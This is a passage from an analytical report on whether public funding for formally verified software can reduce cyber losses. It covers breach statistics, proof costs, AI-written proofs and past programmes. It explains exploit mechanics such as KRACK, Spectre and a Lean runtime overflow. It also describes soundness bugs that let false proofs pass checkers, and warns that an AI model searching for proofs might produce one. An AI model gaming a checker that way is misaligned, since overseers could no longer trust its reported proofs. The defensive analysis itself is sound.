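Governments can also fund defenders directly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, proposes $500m in matching credits, about 19 times the value of ARIA's call. If recipients had to match the government's contribution dollar for dollar, the scheme would support $1bn of spending. But rural hospitals and small water companies might not be able to afford their share. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that Congress instead fund vulnerable groups such as open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities.

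Giving advice costs even less. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) suggests bringing practitioners together in cycles of four to six weeks to study how well AI can analyse code and then write guidance for infrastructure operators. The work could begin almost immediately, but only operators with enough staff could act on the guidance.

### When a proof is worth the extra cost

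Supporters of formal verification reply that finding bugs never shows that none remain. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter that promotes ARIA's call, mentions a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed from 2003 until Anthropic's models reportedly found it, although many programmers had examined the code over those two decades. The example also supports using AI to find bugs, because the models found the flaw without a proof.

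Runtime Verification, which sells verification, argues in *AI is making software harder to secure* that engineers who write a specification may discover a mistaken assumption before they prove anything, because they have to list whom the system trusts and what it must protect. A government could therefore get some benefit from paying for specifications alone, at a fraction of the cost of full proofs.

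The scale of current projects favours the cheaper defences. RAND funded a trial in which Galois and Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections. Galois' *High Voltage* describes this code as already in use in Linux. The systems in DARPA's final searched about 45,000 times as much code, though far less thoroughly.

A cheap defence that stops most attacks can prevent more harm per pound than a proof that stops nearly all of them. Suppose flaws in a component would cause £1m of losses a year. A proof of the component costs £2m, plus £100,000 a year to maintain, and prevents 95% of those losses. Searching for flaws with AI costs £200,000 a year and prevents 80%. After annual costs, the search saves £600,000 a year and the proof saves £850,000. The proof therefore saves £250,000 a year more than the search, and takes eight years to make up for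 its initial £2m cost.

The answer changes for a component that many organisations share. If its flaws would cause £10m of losses a year, the proof recovers its £2m cost in 15 months. The proof also becomes a better investment if attackers obtain stronger AI. In the £1m case, if the search then prevented only 50% of losses, the proof would pay for itself in under four years instead of eight. These figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends mainly on how much damage a component's flaws can cause and how quickly a search loses its value.

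The table compares the main options. The costs come from different kinds of project, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security practice | Mostly staff time and standard products | 6–12 months for RAND's 262 controls | Stolen passwords, poor settings, excessive access | Reduces risk but rules nothing out |
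| AI search and repair | About $152 a task in DARPA's final | About 45 minutes a patch | Millions of lines of existing code | Removes the flaws it finds; others may remain |
| Translation into Rust | $100m proposed for 100 million lines | By 2030, if the plan succeeds | Mainly memory-safety flaws in old code | Strong for most memory errors, except in "unsafe" code |
| Formal verification | About £2.5–3.5m for each ARIA blue team | Four weeks for Signal; about 14 months for ARIA's teams | Specified properties of selected components | Covers every input, if the specification and trusted base are sound |

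Engineers can also combine these methods. Gekker and colleagues propose tools to prove that an AI's rewrite of a program behaves like the original. An engineer could use such a tool to check a translation from C into Rust without writing a full specification of the program. A translation that passed would also keep the original's mistakes, so engineers would need to fix known flaws first and specify where the new version should behave differently.

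## How much cyber risk proven software can remove

Formal verification can prevent an attack only if the attack exploits a software flaw, and many attacks don't. How much risk it could remove therefore depends on how attackers get in, how much of the software they exploit could be replaced with proven versions, and how well the proofs' guarantees hold in practice.

### How attackers get in

The best public figures come from two annual reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025. The table shows how intruders first got in. Its last column gives Mandiant's separate figures for cloud systems, as reported by SecurityWeek. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

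| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant | Mandiant, cloud only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Foothold left by another intruder | – | 10% | – |
| Malicious or compromised website | – | 8% | – |
| Insider | Left out | 6% | 14% |
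| Another organisation's systems | – | 5% | 17% |
| Other | – | 13% | – |

Attackers can trick people into giving them access even when all the software works correctly. Mandiant describes a group that contacted companies' help desks, posed as employees and asked staff to reset passwords and change multi-factor authentication settings.

The shares in the table leave out deliberate misuse by insiders and errors, which is where Verizon counts misconfiguration. Errors account for 8% of all breaches. When both categories are included, software flaws account for about 28% of breaches rather than 31%. Misconfigurations can also last a long time. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions on their cloud accounts.

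The two reports count supplier involvement differently. Verizon's figure is 48% of breaches, which includes any breach in which a third party played some part and overlaps with the other causes. Mandiant's is 5%, which includes only cases in which an intruder first broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another. Proven software at the second organisation would not stop an intruder who arrived through a supplier's legitimate account, but it might help at the supplier if the intruder got in there through a software flaw.

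### Checking the 30–40% estimate

ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks is "pure cyber". The 2026 reports support the lower end of that range, but they measure shares of intrusions, not of costs. ARIA cites the 2025 editions of the same two reports, whose figures were further apart. Mandiant put exploited flaws at 33%, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives Verizon's figure as 20%. ARIA does not explain how it converted these figures into a share of costs.

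Flaws' share of losses could differ greatly from their share of breaches. If flaws start 31% of breaches, and such a breach costs twice as much as any other, they account for 47% of losses (0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.69)). If it costs half as much, they account for 18%. Neither report gives the figures needed to choose between these cases.

Mandiant's 32% may be too low even as a count of intrusions that began with a software flaw. Mandiant counts only flaws listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it counts SQL injection (sending database commands through a web form) separately, although that also exploits faulty code. In another 10% of cases, the intruder took over a foothold that someone else had established, perhaps through a flaw. If flaws were behind all of those footholds, the share would be 42%. An intruder who gets in by phishing may also use a software flaw later to gain more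 control. ARIA's range is therefore plausible, but it is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement.

The rise in Verizon's figure from 20% to 31% does not by itself show that AI has changed how attackers work. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes part of the accompanying fall in stolen credentials to a change in how Verizon counts. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. They also had 50% more of these flaws to fix. Both camps can use this evidence. Faster patching would have prevented many of these breaches without formal verification, but organisations that can't keep up with patches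 would benefit from software that needs fewer of them.

### What the 70% figure measures

Advocates of safer software often say that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws. The figure comes mainly from Microsoft and Google's Chromium project. Microsoft reported in 2019 that such flaws made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, and Chromium found a similar share among the serious flaws in its browser. Both organisations counted flaws rather than attacks, in large products written mostly in C and C++. The share can be very different in other software.

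Mandiant's three most frequently exploited flaws of 2025 show the difference. None was a memory-safety flaw:

- In SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, a missing permission check let anyone upload files to the server.
- In Oracle E-Business Suite, a failure to check who was making a request let outsiders run their own code.
- In Microsoft SharePoint, the server rebuilt program objects from data that an outsider had sent, which also let the outsider run code.

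It would therefore be wrong to multiply 70% by 31% and conclude that memory-safety flaws start 22% of breaches. For the same reason, translating old programs into Rust would leave many commonly exploited flaws in place. A proof could have caught the SAP flaw if the specification had required the server to store a file only when the sender had permission. Someone would have had to write that requirement for every way of uploading a file, including the obscure component that contained the flaw.

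### A rough calculation

The possible reduction in losses is the product of three shares:

reduction = (share of losses from software flaws) × (share of exploited software that is proven and in use) × (share of those flaws that the proofs rule out)

With illustrative values of 0.35, 0.2 and 0.7, the reduction is 4.9%. (The 0.7 is an assumption about proofs, unrelated to the 70% figure for memory safety.) If proven versions replaced 80% of the exploited software instead of 20%, the reduction would be 19.6%. Even perfect proofs of every program would remove at most 35% of losses, because the rest do not come from software flaws.

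On ARIA's starting figure of £5 trillion a year, the lower result is worth about £245bn and the higher one about £980bn. ARIA's £1 trillion estimate therefore matches the case where proven software has replaced most of what attackers now exploit.

Public funding can do most to change the second share, which depends on choosing the right targets. Attackers concentrate on products that face the internet and give access to a lot of data, so replacing a few of these would remove far more risk than replacing many obscure programs. The three flaws above were in huge business systems that nobody is close to verifying. Mandiant also urges organisations to harden the devices at the edge of their networks, which are more like the components that ARIA wants to fund. But replacing a product is usually harder than applying a patch, and Verizon's figures on patching suggest that adoption would be slow.

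The calculation also assumes that attackers give up when their usual route is closed. If half of the blocked attacks succeeded by another route, the two results would fall to about 2.5% and 10%. The figures for cloud systems suggest what attackers might do instead. Exploited flaws start only 6% of those intrusions, while voice phishing, stolen credentials and access through other organisations together start 56%. This doesn't prove that the same attackers switched, because cloud systems differ from ordinary networks in other ways. But attackers do change methods. Email phishing started 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to become the second most common starting point.

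Switching means more work for the attacker. One working exploit can hit thousands of servers automatically, whereas a convincing phone call has usually needed a person on the line. AI may reduce that work too, since Mandiant reports that attackers already use language models to write messages that build trust with a particular victim. ARIA reasonably replies that defenders with fewer software flaws to worry about could spend more effort on the other routes.

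### How AI could change the result

Both reports cover a period before the most capable hacking models appeared. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the malware attackers developed with AI used uncommon techniques. But by early 2026 models were finding serious flaws with much less help. *A flood of useful security reports* (Alden, 2026) contrasts Google's experiments in 2024, in which models needed a good deal of guidance even on small test problems, with Anthropic's report in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon makes the stronger claim that AI is accelerating attacks "from months to hours".

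If AI doubled the losses from software flaws and left other losses unchanged, total losses would rise from 100 to 135, and flaws would account for 52% of them instead of 35%. Proofs covering 20% of exploited software would then remove 9.8, or 7.3% of the new total, but losses would still be 25% higher than before. At 80% coverage, proofs would remove 39.2 and bring losses down to about 96, slightly below the original 100. More capable attackers therefore make each proof more valuable, but a small programme would not offset the damage they do. If AI helped fraudsters more than it helped people who exploit code, the share of losses that proofs could prevent would fall.

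### Failures outside the proven code

The share of flaws that proofs rule out is the hardest of the three to estimate. The best evidence comes from attempts to break verified systems. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers by generating random programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. Different results meant that at least one compiler was wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler that French researchers had largely verified, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. After about six years of processor time, Yang's team had found no case of wrong output in the verified part of CompCert that optimises programs.

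Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 in three verified distributed systems, which keep several computers working on the same data. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the trusted base, where verified code met unverified code or the operating system. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

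A test in 2026 used AI on both sides. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the data-compression library zlib, in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher removed the proofs and documentation, so that Claude would not know that anyone had verified the code, and told it to look for vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

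- The part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, accepted a false file size and crashed when it ran out of memory.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, could write outside a block of memory.

The second bug was an integer overflow, which a proof doesn't rule out if it assumes numbers can be any size. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. An attacker could trigger this with a 156-byte file. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the flaw affected every version of Lean 4 then available, not just this program.

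The main theorem about lean-zip also covers only files that the program compressed itself. It states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. An attacker can send a file that lean-zip's compressor would never have produced. Protection against memory errors when the program reads such a file comes largely from the Lean language itself, so the result is evidence for memory-safe languages as well as for proofs. A commenter on the essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* recommends writing programs directly in a prover's language, so that only the compiler could make the program depart from its proof. Lean-zip was written this way, but its runtime still had to be trusted.

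### Failures of specification

The 2024 work that found ten specification bugs in real libraries tested specifications much as programmers test code. One of its techniques is to make a specification slightly stricter and check whether the existing program still meets it. If it does, the original may have been too weak. For the copying function, an engineer could add the requirement that each byte of `dst` up to `n` must equal the matching byte of `src`. The function would meet this too, which would show the engineer that the first specification did not require any copying. In cases like these, the proofs are sound and the code meets the specification, but the specification does not match what its writers intended.

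The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, exploited a subtler omission. Researchers had proved properties of the four-message exchange that a device and a router use to agree on an encryption key. The proofs covered the protocol, not any product's code. KRACK resends the third message, which makes the device reinstall the same key and reset its packet counter. The device then encrypts new data with the same stream of random-looking bits as before. If k is that stream, and m₁ and m₂ are two messages, the attacker sees m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ combines bits so that two equal values cancel out. Combining the two cancels k and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, so an attacker who can guess one message can work out the other.

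The proofs had established that outsiders could not learn the key and that each side could verify the other's identity. Both properties held during the attack. The specification did not define when a device could install a key, or prohibit installing the same key twice. Manufacturers could correct this with a software update, but no one noticed the omission until more than a decade after the proofs were completed.

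Side channels let attackers bypass a proof by using information that its model leaves out. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, exploits processors' habit of saving time by guessing which instructions will come next. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and a program can detect them by measuring how long it takes to read memory. A proof that one program can't read another's memory usually relies on a model of the processor that leaves out timing. The proof is still correct about what the instructions compute, but the trusted base is wrong because real hardware does more than the model describes. ARIA excludes physical side channels, such as power consumption, from its definition of pure cyber, but warns that attackers will increasingly turn to the inner workings of processors.

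### Bugs in the proof tools

The most worrying bugs of 2026 were in the verification tools themselves. On 22 July Lean (2026) fixed a soundness bug that could make its proof-checking kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not get past Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

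The next bug let Lean accept a false proof. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof passed because Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain complicated data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Lean's developers say Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. A second checker therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to get a false proof accepted.

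The release of 10 August listed fixes for five soundness bugs, including these two, and for a further possible one. Lean's developers acknowledge that two of the five could get past Comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security firm, also using GPT-5.6, had found an error in a routine that extracts parts of a text, not in the kernel this time.

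Verification tools that rely on automatic solvers require trusting more code, because they often accept a solver's answer without a proof that a small checker could confirm. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver. The bug could invalidate proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it.

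These false proofs were deliberate demonstrations, and an engineer would be unlikely to write one by accident. But ARIA warns that an AI model could do so while persistently searching for a proof. Engineers can recover from a faulty checker more easily than from a bad specification, because once developers have fixed the checker, a computer can recheck every old proof and people need to look only at the ones that fail.

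## What verification costs and how far AI has lowered the cost

AI has sharply cut the labour of writing proofs in some projects, most clearly in cryptography. It has done less to cut the work of deciding what a program should do, so the cost of verified software has fallen less than the cost of proofs has.

### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. According to Donaldson, it has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof that the code matches its specification, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. Some accounts give about 27, probably because they include more of the project, such as design, programming or later proofs. Using the higher figure would raise the estimates below by about a third, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

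Some of this effort was needed only because the project was the first of its kind. The seL4 team estimated that it could repeat the work in 8 person-years, presumably because it would already have the tools and know how to structure the proof.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, took about 6 person-years. Its original development contains 42,000 lines written for the proof assistant Rocq. About 6,000 of them are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in each language mean, and 32,000 are the proof of correctness. The proof has about five lines for each line of the compiler, a much lower ratio than seL4's. One likely reason is that CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's language, while the seL4 team had to reason about C.

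Such projects are hard to budget for. Donaldson writes that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to the end, because a small flaw in a definition can force them to rework much of the proof.

### How cost grows with the size of a program

A program twice as long may take four times as much work to verify. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reaches this conclusion from three findings:

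1. The effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length.
2. The length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves.
3. The length of a specification grows in proportion to the length of the code.

Quadratic growth is plausible because the parts of a program can affect each other. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact, and 20 parts form 190, about four times as many.

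But the evidence for this rule is thin, because much of it comes from one kernel, seL4, which one team built. The second finding comes from a study of seL4 and the largest software proofs in one public archive, and the third comes only from components of seL4.

With seL4 as the reference point, rounded to 10,000 lines, the rule becomes a formula:

effort in person-years = 20 × (lines of code ÷ 10,000)² ÷ AI speed-up

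For CompCert's 6,000 lines, the formula gives 7.2 person-years without AI, reasonably close to the actual 6. If effort grew in direct proportion to code size, the estimate would be 12. This is only weak evidence that effort grows with the square of code size, because the two projects used different languages and proved different things.

For a 100,000-line program and a tenfold speed-up, the formula gives 20 × 10² ÷ 10, or 200 person-years. Forty people would need five years even if they could divide the work perfectly. The table applies the formula to programs of several sizes.

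| Program | Lines of code | Person-years without AI | With tenfold speed-up | With hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib, a compression library | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 6 |
| Example in the text | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| SQLite, a database | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 | 49 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

An ARIA team of four could put in 5 person-years over the 15 months from September 2026 to November 2027. Under the formula, the number of lines the team could verify in that time grows with the square root of the AI speed-up, from about 5,000 without AI to 16,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 50,000 with a hundredfold one.

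The result depends heavily on the assumption that effort grows with the square of the amount of code. If effort grew in direct proportion instead, the same team could verify 2,500 lines without AI, 25,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 250,000 with a hundredfold one. Engineers can get closer to proportional growth by dividing a program into parts and verifying them separately. By the formula, ten independent parts of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years without AI, against 2,000 for a single program of 100,000 lines. But this works only if each part relies on a few fixed guarantees about the others. Members of the seL4 project reported that the interfaces between parts "are rarely small or stable".

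### Google DeepMind's verification of Signal

DeepMind's Signal project is among the most ambitious tests so far of AI-written proofs about software already in use. The company says nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol by any method, according to ETV Bharat.

The team compiled libsignal, the library that implements the protocol, for Arm processors and proved properties of the resulting machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents first had to describe in Lean how the processor's instructions, its memory and Linux processes behave. Of the more than six million lines of Lean, about 1.2 million deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect the specifications to the machine code.

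The proofs cover how two people first agree on a shared secret and how their keys keep changing as they talk. Because the keys change, a thief who copies one should not be able to read earlier messages, and should lose access to later ones once the devices have exchanged new secrets.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the guarantees depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that users have to trust. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code. The team also assumed, rather than proved, that the low-level cryptographic operations work correctly. It did not verify the whole Signal app, so the proof would not reveal malicious code elsewhere in the app that copied messages before they were encrypted.

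DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the code it examined. Its system detected both old bugs the team had put back, but detecting two known bugs doesn't establish how many unknown bugs the specifications would miss.

The result is hard to convert into a cost. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not say what the project cost, and that the researchers had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller portions of the code. The project took four weeks, but the labour it used depends on how many people worked on it. Ten people would put in about 0.8 person-years in that time, and 50 would put in almost 4. The computing bill would be extra.

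The project also undermines the first finding behind the formula, that effort grows with the length of the proof. Its proof is about 32 times as long as the whole seL4 development, which has some 200,000 lines. If the finding still held, the work would have taken about 650 person-years. AI agents write long proofs with little human effort, so a proof's length is no longer a good guide to the labour it took.

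### Projects with clearer costs

Several smaller projects report enough detail to estimate how much AI has changed the cost of verification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes the use of an AI system called CryptoProver on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal and other products use. People supplied the specifications for the library's public functions and a trusted library of basic facts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing any of the code that runs.

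Other people had already verified this library, so the model might have learned from their proofs. The researchers found only limited overlap between those proofs and the model's, which suggests that it did more than copy. They also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, write proofs for a Rust implementation of the encryption method ChaCha20 that nobody had formally verified before. This took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

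*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a larger project that used AI agents to verify cryptography written in Rust. The agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated average cost of "a few dollars per line of Rust code". The cost varied widely with the algorithm and the model. The estimate seems to cover only the use of the models, not the researchers' salaries.

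If a person-year costs $200,000, the seL4 proof cost about $460 per line of C, roughly 150 times the $3 a line for AI. But that ratio overstates the saving from AI, because a cryptographic algorithm is usually much smaller than a kernel. For a component of 1,000 lines, the formula gives 0.2 person-years, or $40 a line. By that estimate, AI cut the cost about 13-fold, not counting the cost of the people who guided it.

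Speed-ups from AI look smaller when people count the whole job. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, took 27 working days with AI. (A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory.) The estimated time without AI was five to six months, which would make the work four to five times faster with AI. The estimate comes from an organisation with an interest in Lean's success, and nobody has tested it by doing the work without AI.

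AI agents have moved beyond small algorithms to verified compilers. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a just-in-time compiler, which turns a program into machine code while the program runs. Web browsers use such compilers to run websites' code, and attackers often target them. AI agents wrote the compiler and its proofs in four weeks, with one researcher guiding them. The proof is about 75 times as long as the C code, a ratio that the paper describes as prohibitive for people but practical for agents.

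However, the theorem covers only safety. It rules out certain dangerous behaviour in the machine code, but the compiler could still produce a program that gives the wrong answer. The agents also built a new system, so they could choose a design that suited the proof, whereas engineers who verify an existing program have to work with its design.

In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents moved the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a finished compiler, specification and proof to follow, so the six weeks are not comparable to the 6 person-years the original took. The project is better evidence that AI can keep proofs usable when tools change. The difficulty of doing this used to be another reason to avoid proofs.

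The essay on cyber resilience gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years, assuming no major effort to improve the technology. AI may already have sped up proofs about cryptographic code by more than 10 times. Cryptography is a favourable case because the programs are small, seldom change and often follow a published standard. There is much less evidence about file servers, web browsers or hospital systems.

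### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, but the tasks are usually much shorter than real programs. The benchmark behind Tegmark's 2025 vericoding results gives AI models 12,504 specifications to meet. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, but the languages cannot be compared fairly on these rates because each had its own set of tasks.

In 2026, Tan tested a model on a pilot set of vericoding tasks in Lean. The model solved 46.2% of them when it only tried to correct its errors, and 69.2% when software around it divided each proof into smaller goals and revised failed attempts. Part of the recent progress therefore comes from better ways of using a model, and this kind of progress could continue even if AI companies paused training. The 69.2% is not directly comparable with the earlier 27%, because the pilot covered only some of the tasks.

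Tan's experiments in training models to write Dafny programs gave less impressive results once he removed tasks with weak specifications. On the remaining tasks, training raised the share of programs that passed the verifier from 9.7% to 31.1%. He used open models, so the figures do not show what the best commercial models could do.

He also built a benchmark from curve25519-dalek, the library that CryptoProver later worked on. His preliminary results in May were weak, but the CryptoProver results published in August covered the library's main modules. Although the two efforts used different languages, models and starting material, the contrast shows how quickly a benchmark score can become a poor guide to what is possible.

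Most such tests give the model a specification, which removes one of the hardest parts of the job. *Clever* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 problems in Lean, is an exception. The model first writes a specification from a description of the task, and this has to match a hidden correct specification, which real projects don't have. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the specification.

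The verification company Galois is building its own benchmarks and argues that the field needs tests closer to ordinary engineering. Its *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* says that leading models still struggle to break large proofs into parts, find invariants (facts that stay true throughout a program), repair broken proofs and sustain long chains of reasoning. It recommends keeping test material secret, because models may otherwise repeat proofs from their training data.

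### Deciding what to prove

DeepMind's researchers wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort on Signal went into specifications.

The same imbalance appeared before modern AI in a smaller project, Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area. Its original team spent 233.5 hours writing the specification and informal proofs. Other researchers later encoded that specification for an automatic tool and proved 523 statements about it, which they estimate took 40 to 120 hours (*An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification*, 2020). They did not prove that a finished program met the specification, which would have required more proof work.

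The formula leaves out the work of writing specifications. Suppose this work takes 2 person-years for every 10,000 lines, a figure invented for illustration, and AI does not speed it up. A program of 100,000 lines would then need 20 person-years of specification work. With a tenfold speed-up, proofs would take another 200 person-years, and specifications would be a small part of the total. With a hundredfold speed-up, proofs would take 20, and specifications would be half of the total. A thousandfold speed-up would reduce the total only to 22. AI does help people draft specifications, but some of this work will remain as long as people have to decide what they want the program to do.

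*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a specification error in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that comes in several sizes. One step packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. An AI agent wrote a version that always put two bits in each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. Every required proof succeeded, and the smallest size passed its tests. The researchers found the error only when they compared the larger sizes' output with known correct answers.

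A published standard makes such errors easier to find. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and it keeps each Lean specification close to the structure of the standard so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that engineers can also run the specification on official test data to catch a misreading of the standard before they prove anything about the real code.

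Few ordinary programs have such a standard. A hospital booking system may let a nurse change some appointments but not others because of a decision a manager made 15 years ago. The code shows what the system does, but not whether the manager intended it. An AI model could draft a specification from the code, but it might record an old mistake as a requirement. Someone who knows the hospital still has to review the draft, and may find formal logic harder to read than the original program.

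Reviewing is also slow. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or about seven working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project. Letting AI review its own specifications would be faster, but it could then repeat the same misunderstanding at every stage. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind compares an AI that writes both the goals and the proofs to a student sitting an exam they wrote themselves.

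### Parallel programs, old languages and changing code

Programs that do several things at once are harder to specify and to prove. If two processes each take ten steps, the computer can combine those steps in 184,756 orders. One order might let both processes read a bank balance of £100 before either subtracts its £80 payment. A proof has to cover every order, and the number of orders grows very quickly as processes are added. According to the essay on cyber resilience, the version of seL4 for several processor cores remains unverified partly because researchers lack good ways to reason about such systems. AI may help them develop those methods, but writing proofs faster would not by itself produce them.

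A single mathematical definition would not fit all programs in an old language such as COBOL, because each supplier added its own features. Researchers who attempted a definition of COBOL in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of the language. Translating the programs into a modern language does not fully avoid the problem, because engineers must define what the original does before they can prove that the translation behaves the same way.

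Proofs also need work whenever the code changes. When the seL4 team added one feature that affected how programs reply to each other, updating the proofs took about a person-year. In languages that rely on automatic solvers, proofs can fail after smaller changes. Renaming a variable can make a solver search in a different order and run out of time, even though the program behaves the same. Amazon found that production code written in Dafny stopped passing verification after small, apparently unrelated edits. Donaldson cites engineers on Amazon's authorization system who said these problems had become serious enough to delay releases.

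AI could reduce the cost of maintaining proofs more than almost any other verification cost. If the specifications of its public functions stayed the same, the maintainers of the cryptography library curve25519-dalek could in principle regenerate all its proofs overnight for less than $500. Large programs may not benefit as much, because Galois still counts proof repair among the weaknesses of current models. A new feature also usually needs a new specification, which requires human work.

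### Which costs public money could relieve

Public money could help most where many projects need the same foundations. CryptoProver, for example, started from a trusted library that others had written. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe an open library of computer-science theorems and verified code in Lean. They hope it will do for software what Mathlib, a shared library of hundreds of thousands of theorems, did for mathematics. Amazon and Google DeepMind employ several members of the new library's steering committee, so industry may pay for the parts it needs most. Public funding would add more in areas that attract less commercial interest, such as industrial control systems.

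Standards bodies could publish a machine-readable specification with each new standard and pay independent experts to check it. Every company that implemented the standard could then prove that its code meets the same specification. For older software, governments could pay maintainers and long-serving staff to help write specifications while they still remember why the system works as it does. Grants could also support definitions of COBOL variants, which no single supplier has much reason to fund. They could support research on parallel programs too, although more money may not solve the conceptual problems in that field quickly.

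Funders have less need to subsidise proof-writing for small cryptographic libraries, where using AI can cost less than an engineer's daily pay. Larger programs may still need substantial computing budgets. Funders also have to plan for maintenance after a project ends. A verified login server might stay in use for decades, and someone will have to update its specification and proofs each time it gains a feature.

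## What publicly funded verification has achieved

Governments have funded formal verification for decades, and their earlier programmes suggest what new funding might achieve. The most important questions about each programme are whether its software resisted attack and whether anyone went on to use it. Where the software has been tested against attackers, it has mostly done well. Adoption has been much more uneven, and a good proof has rarely been enough to get software adopted.

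### HACMS and the helicopter under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017 and tried to build vehicles that nobody could hack remotely. AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* put the investment at $50m to $80m over four and a half years, with more than 100 people taking part. The final cost may have been higher, because actual and planned spending for fiscal years 2014 to 2016 alone came to about $82m.

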